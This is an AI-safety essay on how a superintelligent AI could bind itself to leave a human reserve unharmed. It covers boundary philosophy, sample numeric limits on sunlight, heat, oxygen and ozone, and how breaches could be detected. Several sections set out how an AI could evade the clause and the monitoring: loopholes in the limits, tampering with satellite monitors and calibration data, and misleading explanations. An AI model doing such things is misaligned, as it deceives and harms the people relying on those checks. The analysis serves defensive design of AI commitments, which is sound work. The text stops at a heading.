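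Philosophers have met the same problem with people. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick pictures a line around each person in "moral space" and asks whether others may ever cross it. In his natural-rights tradition, taking anything from someone, even a penny or a pin, violates their rights. In *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, Sobel (2012) imagines a pollutant that comes from driving, mowing lawns and making toasters, and whose only effect is an itch once a year. If every unwanted itch counted as a serious crossing, people would have to give up most industry and transport.

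Nozick saw this, and he also saw that many acts can be dangerous together even when each carries too small a risk to worry anyone. He thought it unnecessarily strict to ban all such acts, but he could find no principled point at which a small risk becomes a violation. One of his answers is to let people cross a boundary set by someone's rights if they compensate that person enough to leave them no worse off than they would otherwise have been.

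A superintelligent AI could compensate people for harm more easily than any human polluter could. It could darken the reserve's fields and deliver more bread than the fields ever yielded. That might count as full compensation, but the residents would then depend on the deliveries. Nozick also objects that people fear some boundary crossings even when they expect compensation, and that compensation that only makes up for the loss leaves the whole gain with whoever crosses the boundary.

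He discusses Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks, because each person gains the same freedom they grant. This works between drivers, but the residents of a reserve would gain very little from the freedom to warm the AI's planets.

An AI that promised to have no effect at all on the territory would break that promise within a second, so the residents would have to overlook almost every breach. "No effect" would come to mean "no effect worth mentioning", and the AI could always claim that its latest effect was not worth mentioning.

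### A list of banned acts

The promise could instead name what the AI may not do, such as build a shade at L1, release CFCs or divert a river that flows into the reserve. Such bans leave little to argue about, but they don't cover anything that isn't on the list. When governments phased out CFCs, manufacturers switched largely to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat. Governments didn't agree to cut those until 2016.

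Unlike the manufacturers, states sometimes look for loopholes. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union developed a missile whose warhead would enter orbit and come down before circling the Earth once, and the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, accepted that this didn't break the treaty.

*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* discusses an idea from the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad). He thinks a limited set of rules could make human survival very likely, for instance by ruling out violence and pandemics, without anyone having to teach an AI much ethics. A commenter replies that no finite set of rules would be enough.

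The commenter is probably right that a list of acts could never be complete, because there's no end to the ways of blocking sunlight. A list of quantities could be complete, at least for harms that warm or cool the whole planet for long. Any such harm has to change one of the four inputs to the Earth's energy balance, which are sunlight, the share of it that the Earth reflects, heat from machines and the greenhouse effect.

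### Flow limits at the border

A flow limit sets a maximum or minimum for how much of something measurable crosses into the reserve. A minimum for sunlight covers dimming by a shade, a swarm or a cloud of dust, and the residents needn't know which the AI has built. A flow limit doesn't cover anything that nobody thought to measure, and an AI could also exploit the way people measure.

Each limit has to specify a period and an area. Suppose the AI may not reduce a year's sunlight by more than 0.1%. Since 0.1% of a year's daylight is about four hours, the AI could black out the Sun completely for that long and stay within the limit. If the limit applied to the average over the whole reserve, the AI could keep one valley dark all year.

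The promise also needs a baseline. Nozick asks whether compensation for someone whose position was already improving or getting worse should be measured from where they were or where they were heading. The ozone layer over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level around 2066. If the limit compared future ozone with the level on the day of signing, the AI could cancel all further recovery without breaking the promise. If it compared each year with the one before, an AI could remove only 0.1% of the sunlight every year and still have removed nearly 10% after a century.

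### Required conditions inside the reserve

The AI could promise results, for example that the reserve's average temperature will stay within half a degree of today's. Such a promise would cover causes that nobody has listed, including future inventions.

But nature and the residents change the temperature too. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. If an AI promised to keep the temperature steady as part of leaving people alone, it would have to manage their climate. It would have to offset volcanoes and the residents' own coal smoke, so it would have a reason to put up a sunshade or to insist that people stop burning coal.

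The AI could also meet the listed conditions and neglect everything else. For example, a complete Dyson swarm could keep the Earth fairly warm but in total darkness. Conditions about people's feelings are no safer, since an AI that had promised to keep the residents content could sell them cheap sedatives. Nozick raises a similar possibility in a footnote, where he asks whether someone whose risky acts frighten others could give them tranquillisers instead of compensation.

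### Buffer zones

An AI could promise to keep its machines out of an area larger than the reserve. The widest version on the ground would ban them everywhere on Earth, even if humans live on only part of it. That would deal with waste heat, diverted rivers and factory gases without anyone having to measure them, and it would cover chemicals nobody has invented yet.

A buffer would not protect the Earth's sunlight, so the AI would also have to keep clear the tapering tube of space through which that light arrives. Machines outside the tube can't block the light, but they can still warm the planet with infrared, and worn-out satellites can fall into the atmosphere. An AI could also keep its own machines out of the buffer and pay humans to run factories there, or release organisms it had designed, so the promise would have to cover contractors and products as well as machines.

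An empty ring around a regional reserve could also trap the people inside. Nozick worries about a rich enemy who buys all the land around someone so that they can't leave without trespassing. Buying a right of way in advance doesn't fully solve this, because the enemy could also own the land further out, which leaves the question of "exit to where?" The residents would need a route through the ring to a place that would let them in.

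### A general duty not to cause significant harm

The broadest workable promise would be "I will not cause significant harm to the reserve by any means". It covers new technology and needs no list of banned methods. Its weakness is the word "significant", which lawyers take to mean more than detectable but less than serious. An AI could answer each complaint with an excellent argument that the harm was too small to count or had some other cause.

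Allowing activities whenever their benefits exceed their costs could make things worse. Nozick proposes this test for pollution because forbidding all of it would exclude too much. He judges benefits and costs by whether the people who benefit would pay enough to compensate those who suffer. Noisier planes may fly, for example, if passengers gain more than the airport's neighbours lose. But the Sun's energy might be worth so much to an AI that capturing it would pass this test however much that harmed the Earth.

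He also limits his discussion to property. He admits that someone could send pollution high above everyone's land and turn the sky a murky grey-green, and says this would be undesirable, but leaves the case open. A general duty should therefore name things that nobody owns, such as the sky, the sea and darkness at night.

### Can mathematics say what a boundary is?

All six forms depend on somebody choosing what to forbid. Some AI safety researchers hope to avoid this by mathematically defining a boundary and what it means to violate one. Andrew Critch, who wrote the story about the production web, has done the most work on this. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* dates his first post on boundaries to July 2022 and the mathematical one to October. It also notes that the approach is attractive because it could work even if an AI never valued humans for their own sake.

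The definition uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that stands between a thing and its surroundings, so that the two affect each other only through it. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a statistical partition between internal, sensory, active and external variables, and suggests that social groups could have their own blankets. In a simple example from *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a light shone at you affects your brain only through your eyes.

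Critch calls the inside V (for viscera), the outside E (environment), the actions A and the perceptions P. Influence that gets in by some other route is infiltration, and he measures it with mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another:

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

The dashes mark the next moment, and the upright bar means "given". If you already know everything about the inside and the boundary now, infiltration is how much more you could predict about the inside by also knowing the outside. (He also defines exfiltration, in which the inside leaks out, as when someone reads your mind.)

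Suppose a woman lives in a hut with a doorbell. When a visitor rings, she may open the door or ignore it. Once you know whether the bell is ringing, knowing about the visitor doesn't help you predict what she will do, so infiltration is zero. Now suppose the visitor pumps sleeping gas through the floor during half the minutes of the day, chosen at random, and she sleeps whenever the gas is on and stays awake otherwise. Someone who knows about the hut and the bell can predict whether she will be asleep in the next minute only if they also know about the gas, so infiltration is one bit per minute. If the gas worked only half the time, infiltration would work out to about 0.31 bits per minute.

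This would help to define entry. A program that gets into a hospital's computers through a security flaw has entered by the wrong route, whether or not anyone would call it a machine. But the definition does not work well for harm without entry, for several reasons.

If the visitor left the gas on all the time, the woman would never wake, and infiltration would fall to zero because there would be nothing left to predict. A shade that permanently blocked a tenth of the sunlight would also carry no information. To detect it, the calculation would have to include possible worlds without the shade, and somebody would have to decide which worlds to include and how likely each was.

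The result also depends on what counts as the boundary. Everything that reaches a reserve passes through the air, ground or sky at its edge. If the boundary includes all of that, poison gas arrives through the proper channel and infiltration is again zero. If only the border posts and radio receivers count, ordinary wind is a violation. Drafters would again have to make a list. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a written exchange, Dalrymple agrees that protecting boundaries wouldn't be enough, and that people would need to specify things like clean air and water separately. A commenter asks how much of a toxin someone could feed you before it became a violation, and whether the carbon dioxide in his own breath would count.

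Harm can also come through a person's normal inputs. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* objects that knowing an attacker can reach you only through those inputs doesn't help much. He thinks that with a superintelligence outside, people might have to take no input at all for a very long time, because they don't understand their own minds well enough to rule out weaknesses. People can also open a boundary by consent, as in Dalrymple's example of a patient who agrees to surgery, and a resident who had agreed to listen to the AI would have opened hers in the same way.

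A promise needs a mathematical definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary", because an AI has to be able to tell in advance which plans would break the promise. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, a paraphrase of the AI researcher's views, reports that he wanted such a definition, which nobody had supplied. Demski also argued that Markov blankets can't easily follow things that move, such as a hopping grasshopper, though he later withdrew the argument. That problem matters less for a reserve because land doesn't move.

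### A sample clause

Mathematics doesn't yet remove the need to choose numbers, so this report tentatively proposes its own below. Each limit is relative to what the reserve would have been like without the AI.

| Quantity | What the AI may not do |
|---|---|
| Visible light | Change the yearly sunlight on any part of the reserve, in any colour, by more than 0.1%, or block more than 1% at any moment |
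| Infrared | Raise or lower the infrared reaching the Earth from space by more than 0.1 watts per square metre of its surface, averaged over a year |
| Added heat | Release more than 0.1 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, or warm the air entering the reserve by more than 0.1 °C, averaged over a year |
| Oxygen | Lower oxygen's share of the air by more than 0.01 percentage points |
| Ozone | Lower the ozone above any part of the reserve by more than 1% in any month |

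**Visible light.** Crops and forests already experience changes in sunlight of about 0.1% over the Sun's 11-year cycle. If harvests fell in proportion to light, a field that yields five tonnes of wheat would lose five kilograms. The limit applies to each colour because plants depend on particular wavelengths, and an AI could otherwise block most of the red light and add green to keep the total the same. The 1% ceiling stops the AI from saving up its allowance to cause a blackout.

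**Infrared.** A change of 0.1 watts per square metre would warm or cool the Earth by about 0.03 °C, or 0.075 °C with feedbacks, which is less than the usual year-to-year difference. The limit covers decreases as well as increases because about half of the Sun's energy reaches us as infrared, and an AI could filter that out while letting visible light through. The limit wouldn't constrain an AI much. A swarm that radiated evenly in all directions could still catch about 0.03% of the Sun's output, more than five billion times what humans use, and one that pointed its radiators away from the Earth could catch far more (arithmetic).

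The same limit applied to heat released at the ground comes to 51 terawatts, about two and a half times present human energy use. Incoming air needs its own limit because an AI could otherwise release all 51 terawatts from a zone 1,000 km across just upwind and warm the air at the border by as much as 4 °C. That limit, 0.1 °C, is close to the warming the planet-wide limit would allow anyway.

**Oxygen.** I set the limit at a loss of 0.01 percentage points as an early warning. Nobody would notice a loss that small, which is like climbing about four metres. But an AI that came close to the limit would be doing something enormous, because reaching it would mean removing about 570 billion tonnes of oxygen, roughly what fuel burning uses in 15 years at today's rate (arithmetic).

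**Ozone.** A 1% loss of ozone lets in slightly more than 1% more of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn. The limit on ozone loss has to be local and monthly, because a hole as large as the one over Antarctica in September 2025, which halved the ozone there for two months, would lower the global yearly average by only 0.4% (calculated for this report).

These figures are like speed limits, which people can defend as reasonable but which could easily have been a little higher or lower. None of them marks a point where harm begins. Nozick had trouble finding such a point for risk, and I don't think there is one for sunlight either.

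### How an AI could get round the clause

Each of the first three limits allows a change of about 0.1 watts per square metre in the energy the Earth absorbs. An AI that used all three allowances to warm the planet would add about 0.3 watts per square metre, or 0.2 °C with feedbacks. If 20 independent AIs made the same promise and all did this, the warming would be more than 4 °C, although each had kept its word (arithmetic). Nozick noted that when many small acts by different people add up to a danger, no one person is responsible for it, and that deciding which acts to permit seems to need some central authority. To prevent this, the AIs would have to share a single allowance.

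The promise has to keep its separate limits, and any limit on the total change in the Earth's energy should add up the warming and the cooling instead of subtracting one from the other. If only the net change were limited, an AI could block 1% of the Earth's sunlight, which would remove about 2.4 watts per square metre, and release about 1,200 terawatts of heat to replace it. The net change would be zero and the average temperature would stay the same, but every field would lose 1% of its light. Winds and rainfall could also shift, because the machines would give off heat day and night, wherever they stood, whereas the lost sunlight would have fallen mostly on the tropics around midday.

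The clause also leaves out two of the four inputs to the energy balance, the greenhouse effect and the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects. An AI could burn fuel until it reached the oxygen limit. If all the carbon dioxide stayed in the air, its concentration would rise by about 70 parts per million, a sixth of today's level, and the added gas would trap about 0.8 watts per square metre. That is eight times the limit on heat, but the limit wouldn't apply, because the extra heat would be trapped sunlight, not heat released by the machines (arithmetic). The AI could also spread soot on Greenland, which would make the ice reflect less sunlight.

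Others are harder to spot. The clause allows 0.1% more visible light as well as 0.1% less, and an AI with mirrors in orbit could deliver all of the extra light at night, when it would be about as bright as 200 full Moons (arithmetic). Many plants time their flowering by the length of the night, and moths, bats and newly hatched turtles rely on darkness. The limit fails because it is set as a percentage of daytime light and lets the AI choose when to add the extra.

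Some routes for harm also don't exist yet. A careful list drawn up in 1925 would have left out CFCs, which came into use as refrigerants around 1930.

### Combining the forms

Several of these gaps close if the promise combines different kinds of wording. I'd start with a buffer that keeps all the AI's machines off the Earth and out of the tube of sunlight. The AI then couldn't burn fuel here, send smoke over a neighbour or spread soot from a factory, and the limits on heat and oxygen would become a backup. Flow limits would have to cover only what still arrives from space, which is light by day and night, ultraviolet, infrared and falling debris.

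Required conditions could serve as an alarm. If the temperature or the ozone left an agreed range, the AI would have to reduce its own effects towards zero, and could do nothing else about the problem unless the residents asked. If a volcanic eruption set off the alarm, the AI would have to give up some energy, but it wouldn't gain control of the climate. But if the reserve had come to rely on a shade, removing it too quickly would itself be a disaster, so the AI would have to phase it out slowly.

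The general duty would cover any harm the limits left out, but the promise should say that keeping within the limits is no defence. Otherwise, the AI could point to five limits it had respected as proof that it had caused no significant harm. The promise could also require the AI to announce any new kind of activity and wait for the residents to agree.

That last rule reverses the usual one, under which people may do whatever the list doesn't forbid. It would still have allowed CFCs, because even Lovelock judged them harmless at first. People can refuse only what they understand well enough to worry about, and they would understand an AI's new technology less well than chemists understood refrigerants.

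### Why information and trade resist numbers

Limits on quantity work for heat because its effects grow fairly predictably with the amount, so two terawatts warm the planet about twice as much as one. The damage a message does isn't proportional to its length. The genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 has about 30,000 letters and, at two bits per letter, would fit in 7.5 kilobytes, or about 1,250 words of plain text. Instructions for a vaccine might take up the same space, so a limit on kilobytes couldn't block one and allow the other.

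The persuasion experiments suggest that a limit on how much information the AI can send is still worth having, but it only makes persuasion slower and easier to inspect. The AI would choose what to send, and one true sentence at the right moment, such as the news that a neighbouring country had opened its border, might be enough.

The obvious measures of trade don't show how easily the AI could use it as a threat. Suppose the AI could sell the reserve no more than 5% of what its residents consumed. Insulin would fit easily within that limit because it makes up a tiny share of spending, yet it is one of the goods the AI could most easily use as a threat. A 50% cap on imported films and furniture would be much safer.

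A more useful figure for trade would be how many months the reserve could manage if all deliveries stopped, counted separately for food, power and each essential medicine. For information, the nearest equivalent might be the number of residents who could check the AI's claims without its help. The AI could reduce that number to zero without saying anything false, if its answers were so good that people stopped learning how to check them.

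## Could humans tell that a limit had been broken, and by whom?

People already run instruments that would show, within a few years, a serious breach of the limits on sunlight, heat or the best-known gases. They have nothing comparable for persuasion. The instruments help only if the AI doesn't interfere with them or the people who read them.

### Sunlight

Satellites have measured solar irradiance without a gap for 48 years (Kopp 2026, *Updates (Including Two ‘Final’ Final Updates) to Total Irradiance Monitor Data*). The Sun's output varies by 0.1% over its 11-year cycle and by up to 0.3% over its 27-day rotation. It also varies by perhaps 0.05% over a century (Kopp 2021, *Science Highlights and Final Updates from 17 Years of Total Solar Irradiance*), but this figure is the least certain because the record is so short.

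The instrument in that paper worked from 2003 to 2020. Its noise was about 0.0002%, and its absolute reading was accurate to about 0.035%. When Venus passed in front of the Sun in 2004 and 2012, the instrument recorded a dip of about 0.1%. Mercury's crossings should have caused dips of 0.004%, but the Sun's flicker mostly hid them. A shade that suddenly blocked 0.1% of the sunlight, the limit in the sample clause, would be as easy to spot as Venus was.

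If an AI blocked only 0.05% of sunlight, half the normal change over a solar cycle, someone who watched only the satellite record might blame a weak cycle. But the Earth would cool by only about 0.1 K, even with feedbacks (arithmetic), so a shade small enough to be mistaken for the solar cycle would not do much harm.

A shade probably wouldn't pass for natural variation in sunlight for long, because nearly all of the Sun's variation comes from magnetic fields on its surface, which telescopes can map. Chatzistergos, Krivova and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the SATIRE-S irradiance reconstruction*, sorted each point on the Sun's disc into dark spots, bright magnetic patches and quiet surface, and added up the light each should give off. The result matched the readings of NASA's current instrument with a correlation of 0.98. *Reconstructing Total Solar Irradiance with the help of MHD simulations*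 describes a model that reproduces 95% of the measured variation without using it as an input. A shade wouldn't change the Sun's magnetic field, so the measured light would fall below what the maps predict.

An AI could instead dim the sunlight slowly. According to NASA's *TSIS TIM Level 3 Total Solar Irradiance 24-Hour Means*, the current instrument may drift by up to 0.001% a year. A shade that grew at that rate would block 0.05% of sunlight after 50 years. The magnetic maps would probably reveal it by then, since Chatzistergos and colleagues could estimate the change in sunlight between 1976 and 2019 to within 0.17 watts per square metre. A 0.05% shade would block about four times that much.

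Neither model would reveal a shade that was already in place when the measurements began, because both take the Sun's absolute brightness from the satellites. People would need a second monitor outside the shadow. Two instruments, each accurate to 0.035%, should reveal a difference of about 0.1%. A small telescope with a solar filter would also show a single solid shade, though not a cloud of dust, because a solid shade that blocked 0.05% of the sunlight would, by calculation, look about 70% as wide as Venus did in 2012.

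### Heat

The most direct way to look for added heat is to measure the Earth's energy imbalance. Satellites measure the sunlight coming in, the sunlight reflected and the heat going out. Thousands of robotic floats drift through the oceans, diving to about 2 km every ten days to measure the water's temperature. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) estimate that the oceans take up about 91% of the surplus heat and that the imbalance was 1.04 watts per square metre for 2006–2025, with a range of 0.82 to 1.25.

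The two methods aren't fully independent, because scientists anchor the level of the satellite series to an estimate of ocean heat. The methods also give somewhat different trends. Since 2001, the imbalance has grown by 0.30 ± 0.1 watts per square metre per decade according to the floats and other ocean data, and by 0.44 ± 0.13 according to the satellites. Single analyses can look far more precise. *Locally stationary Argo ocean heat content estimates* (2026) gives a heating rate of 0.843 ± 0.018 watts per square metre for roughly the top kilometre of the sea, but that margin comes from one statistical method and wouldn't include error from a fault shared by all the floats.

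If an AI's machines added 0.1 watts of heat per square metre, that would be about two and a half times human energy use. WMO's *Earth's climate swings increasingly out of balance* (2026) puts the heat going into the ocean at about 18 times human energy use. The addition would look like two or three years of the existing trend in Earth's energy imbalance. The uncertainty in that trend over a decade is at least as large, so the addition could easily take more than ten years to show. The signal in the imbalance would also fade as the planet warmed and radiated the extra heat away. But the warming would be less than 0.1 K even with feedbacks, so the breach would be small as well as hard to detect.

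If the AI added 1 watt per square metre, it would roughly double the imbalance, and the floats should detect that within a few years. Thermometers would respond more slowly because the oceans delay the warming, but the floats can measure the heat the oceans absorb.

Looking for the machines would be quicker. To heat the Earth by 0.1 watts per square metre from the ground, the AI would need the equivalent of 51,000 one-gigawatt data centres, which anyone with an infrared camera in orbit could find.

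### Reflected sunlight

An AI could also cool the Earth by raising its albedo, the share of sunlight it reflects, for example by brightening clouds. In *Detection limits of albedo changes induced by climate engineering*, Seidel, Feingold and colleagues (2014) tested how large an increase would have to be for us to detect it. They added artificial increases to satellite data from 2000 to 2012 and ran standard statistical tests. With five years of data before a sudden increase and one year after, the albedo had to rise by 0.002, from 0.293 to 0.295, to give a 95% chance of detection.

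That is equivalent to about 0.7 watts per square metre, enough to cool the Earth by about 0.5 K with feedbacks if it lasted (arithmetic). A breach by this route could therefore do noticeable harm before anyone was sure it had happened. Gradual changes were harder to detect than sudden ones. Changes in small areas were also harder to detect. In two patches of the Pacific about 100 km across, the albedo had to rise by 0.04 to 0.05 to be detectable.

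Longer records would help, but better instruments wouldn't help much, because the natural variation in clouds and ice is about 2.5 times the measurement error. With the scatter that Seidel and colleagues found, humans would have an even chance of detecting a sudden change of 0.1 watts per square metre after about 17 years, if they also had 17 years of data from before it (arithmetic). That assumes nothing else was changing, which isn't true now.

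People could look for the equipment here too. Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026), in *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*, considered whether a country could secretly cool its neighbours by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. They argue that satellites already monitoring sulphur pollution would find the plumes, and that observers would notice the aircraft, long before the climate changed. An AI might be harder to detect, because it might use some other material or release it from above.

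### Records that could lapse

These checks depend on a few ageing satellites. *State of CERES* (Loeb, 2026) lists six instruments that measure the Earth's reflected sunlight and outgoing heat, on four satellites launched between 1999 and 2017. One successor, Libera, is due to launch in 2027, and nobody has plans for another. The climate scientist Thorsten Mauritsen warns in Stockholm University's *Earth's Energy Imbalance More Than Doubled in Recent Decades* (2025) that Libera could be the only instrument left by the early 2030s.

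The sunlight record has already come close to having a gap. NASA lost its replacement monitor in 2011 when the satellite failed to reach orbit. The magazine Aerospace America describes how staff in Colorado then kept the old satellite running on a failing battery by putting it to sleep and waking it on every orbit. Each instrument reads slightly differently, so scientists can join two records only if the old and new instruments run at the same time for a while, and an AI that wanted to hide a slow change could wait for a gap.

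### Gases and ozone

Forster and colleagues put carbon dioxide in 2025 at 425.6 parts per million, give or take 0.4. Their estimate of emissions from fossil fuels and industry is less certain, with a margin of error of 3.1 billion tonnes a year, roughly what India emits. If an AI secretly released that much every year for 50 years, and half stayed in the air, it would add about 10 parts per million and warm the Earth by about 0.1 K (arithmetic).

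Two separate networks of stations measure the main CFCs. In 2018, American scientists reported that CFC-11, a banned gas used to make foam, was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected, apparently because someone had been releasing more of it since about 2012. Within a year, scientists using stations in South Korea and Japan had traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

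Less common gases get less attention. For some minor ones, Forster and colleagues had to extrapolate from measurements made in the mid-2010s. These gases matter little today, but if an AI began making one in bulk, people might not notice for years.

Oxygen is easy to check. The scientist Ralph Keeling has measured it since around 1990, and his methods can detect changes of about one part per million, a hundredth of the sample clause's limit. Ozone is harder, because the amount over one place in a given month can differ by several per cent from the same month a year earlier. A steady 1% loss might take a decade or more to stand out.

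### Opinions

The magnetic maps show how bright the Sun should be if nobody is shading it. Opinions have no comparable baseline. The persuasion experiments used a control group for this, but no control group remains once an AI can talk to everyone in the reserve.

A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. It could show that support for a closed border had fallen from 55% to 45%, but not whether the AI, a bad harvest or a good speech was responsible. A shift of three points, which a poll might miss, could decide a close vote, so the residents could lose the reserve because of a breach too small to detect.

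The residents could get a baseline by opening the AI's channel in randomly chosen districts first and comparing them with the rest. This would be worth doing, though the AI's influence could spread as people talk to friends in other districts, and the AI could behave well until the trial ended. Trade is easier to monitor because a land register lists who owns each farm and officials can count the insulin in a warehouse, but neither check would show that a human buyer was spending the AI's money.

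### Finding the cause

Even if people notice a change, they have to separate the AI's share from human emissions, volcanoes and the Sun. Climate scientists do this by matching patterns. In the method called optimal fingerprinting, they use climate models to calculate the pattern of change that each cause should produce, then look for the mixture that best fits the observations:

observed change = β₁ × (pattern from greenhouse gases) + β₂ × (pattern from volcanoes and the Sun) + … + natural noise

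Each β multiplies the modeled effect of one cause. If its plausible range excludes zero, scientists have detected that cause's effect. If the range includes 1, the models got the size of the effect about right.

Each cause leaves a different pattern because it acts on a different part of the energy balance. The table gives the main direct effects.

| Cause | Sunlight above the atmosphere | Surface | Stratosphere |
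|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | No change | Warms | Cools |
| A brighter Sun | Rises, along with the Sun's magnetic activity | Warms | Warms |
| A large volcanic eruption | No change | Cools for a year or two | Warms for a year or two |
| A shade in space | Falls, with no change on the Sun | Cools | Cools |
| Waste heat on the ground | No change | Warms, most near the machines | Changes little |

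Forster and colleagues used three such statistical methods and attributed 1.24 °C of the 1.26 °C of warming in 2016–2025 to humans, with a likely range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C. An AI whose effect looked like human pollution could add 0.1 °C that nobody could detect within that half-degree range.

The pattern of warming can show that carbon dioxide caused it, but not who released the gas, because carbon dioxide from an AI's power station is the same as carbon dioxide from a human's. People would have to trace the gas back along the wind, as they did with CFC-11, or watch the chimneys. A buffer that kept all AI machines off the Earth would make this much simpler, because any new smoke would come from humans, and the AI would be responsible for any new object blocking sunlight that humans hadn't built. But if several AIs had made the promise, each could blame the others.

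### When the AI can reach the instruments

An AI that dimmed sunlight might also tamper with the satellites that measure it. If the reserve ends at the top of the atmosphere, the best instruments are outside it. NASA's current sunlight monitor is on the International Space Station and takes in light through an opening about 8 mm wide. The AI could hide a 0.1% drop in sunlight by shining a beam of about 0.07 milliwatts into that opening, which is less than a tenth of the power of a laser pointer (arithmetic).

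It could also change the data afterwards. Within the past year, Kopp revised the results from all three instruments of this type, two of which no longer work. He had good reasons, and scientists often correct old data, so a false correction wouldn't look unusual.

Instruments can agree with each other and still be wrong. Before 2003, the accepted value for solar irradiance was about 1,366 watts per square metre, and the satellites in orbit agreed on it. Then a new instrument read 1,361. Scientists took several years to establish that the older instruments were all reading about 0.35% too high, largely because they shared a layout that let in stray light. To settle the matter, they built a ground facility to test such instruments in a vacuum at full solar power. In 2021, it was still the only one of its kind. An AI that altered that facility could bias every instrument tested there.

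Simpler instruments are harder to corrupt. A glass thermometer has no software, and anyone can check it in a bucket of melting ice. Many weather stations have used a glass ball that focuses sunlight and burns a line into a strip of card, leaving a paper record of every sunny hour. People have also recorded when Kyoto's cherry trees blossom, with gaps, since the ninth century, and when the ice breaks up on the Torne River in Finland since 1693. The table compares these checks, using rough estimates of what each could show.

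| Check | Smallest change it might show | What the AI would have to do to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite sunlight monitors | About 0.1% of sunlight, within days if sudden | Mislead a few spacecraft, or edit their data |
| Ocean floats | A few tenths of a watt per square metre, over a decade | Edit the data that the floats send by radio |
| Glass thermometers and paper logs | A few tenths of a degree, over a decade or two | Reach thousands of people and places |
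| River ice, blossom and harvest dates | About half a degree, over decades | Hold the climate itself steady |

The most precise checks, such as satellites and ocean floats, are the easiest to fake. An AI that controlled all of them, but not the thermometers, might be able to hide a shade that blocked 0.2% of sunlight, which would eventually cool the Earth by nearly 0.4 K (arithmetic). Harvests would be a poor check on their own because they vary by far more than 1% from year to year, but a drastic change would soon show up in them.

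An AI would also find it hard to fake different kinds of measurements consistently. If less sunlight reached Earth, the oceans would cool and contract, sea level would drop slightly, and ice would spread. To hide the shade, the AI would have to alter satellite, ocean float and tide gauge data by matching amounts.

Independent teams help if they use different tools as well as different staff. Two teams that both rely on the AI's software to analyse their data would count as one. Scientists argued for years about whether the Sun had brightened between 1986 and 1996, because teams that joined the satellite records in different ways got different answers. Chatzistergos and colleagues compared these records with magnetic maps from Mount Wilson in California and images of the Sun from Meudon, near Paris, many of them photographs, and found no sign of the rise. A photograph already in a cupboard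 in 1990 couldn't have been altered to win a later argument, but a digital scan of it could be, so the originals are worth keeping.

### When the AI has an explanation

An AI might not need to tamper with measurements if it could persuade people to misinterpret them. For example, the Earth's energy imbalance rose quickly in 2023 and 2024, and researchers are still investigating why. Suggested causes of its longer-term rise include greenhouse gases, cleaner air and a loss of low cloud. If an AI had caused part of the jump, it could attribute it all to whichever of these was most convincing.

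The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Why is Earth's Energy Imbalance Growing?* reports that any adequate explanation of the growing imbalance must match reflected sunlight and outgoing heat separately, under clear and cloudy skies, region by region. These requirements would rule out many false explanations, but a superintelligent AI could probably find one that met them all, and the residents' scientists would be slow to find the flaw.

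Humans would do better to settle as much as possible in advance. Reflective proposes modelling the traces that different stratospheric spraying programmes would leave, so that people can later compare them with observations. A reserve could publish such predictions for shades, heat and gases on paper. If the promise also required the AI to cut back whenever a reading left an agreed range, the AI would have to act immediately, and its explanation would affect only what happened the next year.

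### Whether there is still time

Detecting a breach is only useful if people can still do something about it. If an AI's heat doubled every year, it would go from 0.1 to 1 watt per square metre in a little over three years, while scientists might need more than ten years to confirm the first 0.1 watt. With growth that fast, counting the AI's machines would be safer than waiting for the climate to respond.

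Some breaches, such as releasing a gas that lasts 50,000 years, would also be impossible to undo by the time anyone found them.

The CFC-11 case went well partly because China's government could inspect and close the factories. The residents of a reserve might have no such power over an AI. They could publish their evidence, stop trading or appeal to other AIs, and if none of that worked, they would at least have a warning. With a few years' notice of a growing shade, they could store grain and build lamps and greenhouses, though probably not enough to replace sunlight.

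## Would an AI that stays out also pay to keep its effects out?

An AI that guarantees humans a reserve gives up the use of that territory. To keep the reserve liveable, the AI must also limit what it does everywhere else, which can mean giving up millions of times as much. An AI might therefore willingly stay out of the reserve but still heat it and block its sunlight.

### What each cost comes to

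If the reserve is the whole Earth, the AI loses about 0.2% of the planets' mass and about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, which is the share that lands on the Earth.

Suppose the AI builds a complete swarm of collectors at half the Earth's distance from the Sun. If it leaves an empty belt to let the Earth's sunlight through, it loses 0.5% of the Sun's light, unless it builds more collectors behind the belt.

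The swarm's heat is a bigger problem. At any time, the Earth is above the horizon for a quarter of the swarm. In a crude design, shields stop those collectors from radiating outwards, so all the heat has to leave through the other three quarters. The shielded collectors then run at about 710 K and the rest at about 600 K. Without shields, they would all run at 557 K. Hotter collectors get less work out of the same sunlight, so the AI loses just over 1% of the work it could have had (arithmetic).

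| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|
| The sunlight that lands on the Earth | 0.000000045% |
| Light that passes through an empty belt, with no collectors behind it | 0.5% |
| Work lost by shielding the Earth from the swarm's heat, in the crude design | Just over 1% |
| Everything beyond the size at which unshielded heat breaks the sample clause's infrared limit | 99.97% |

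A cleverer design would send heat in every direction except toward the Earth and might lose almost nothing. The shield on NASA's James Webb Space Telescope already cuts about 200 kilowatts of sunlight to a fraction of a watt with five thin layers. But those layers weigh about 200 grams per square metre, nearly half as much as Peters's solar panels, and every collector would need a shield because each one passes the Earth's side on every orbit.

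An AI that shares the planet would also give up far more power by keeping its effects out of the reserve than by staying out itself. Suppose the reserve is a tenth of the Earth's land. If machines could use Forethought's 10¹⁶ watts across the whole Earth, staying out might reduce that by a tenth. Keeping to the sample clause's 51 terawatts of released heat would reduce it by more than 99% (arithmetic). The AI could avoid much of this loss by using solar panels no darker than the ground under them.

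### Yudkowsky's $77

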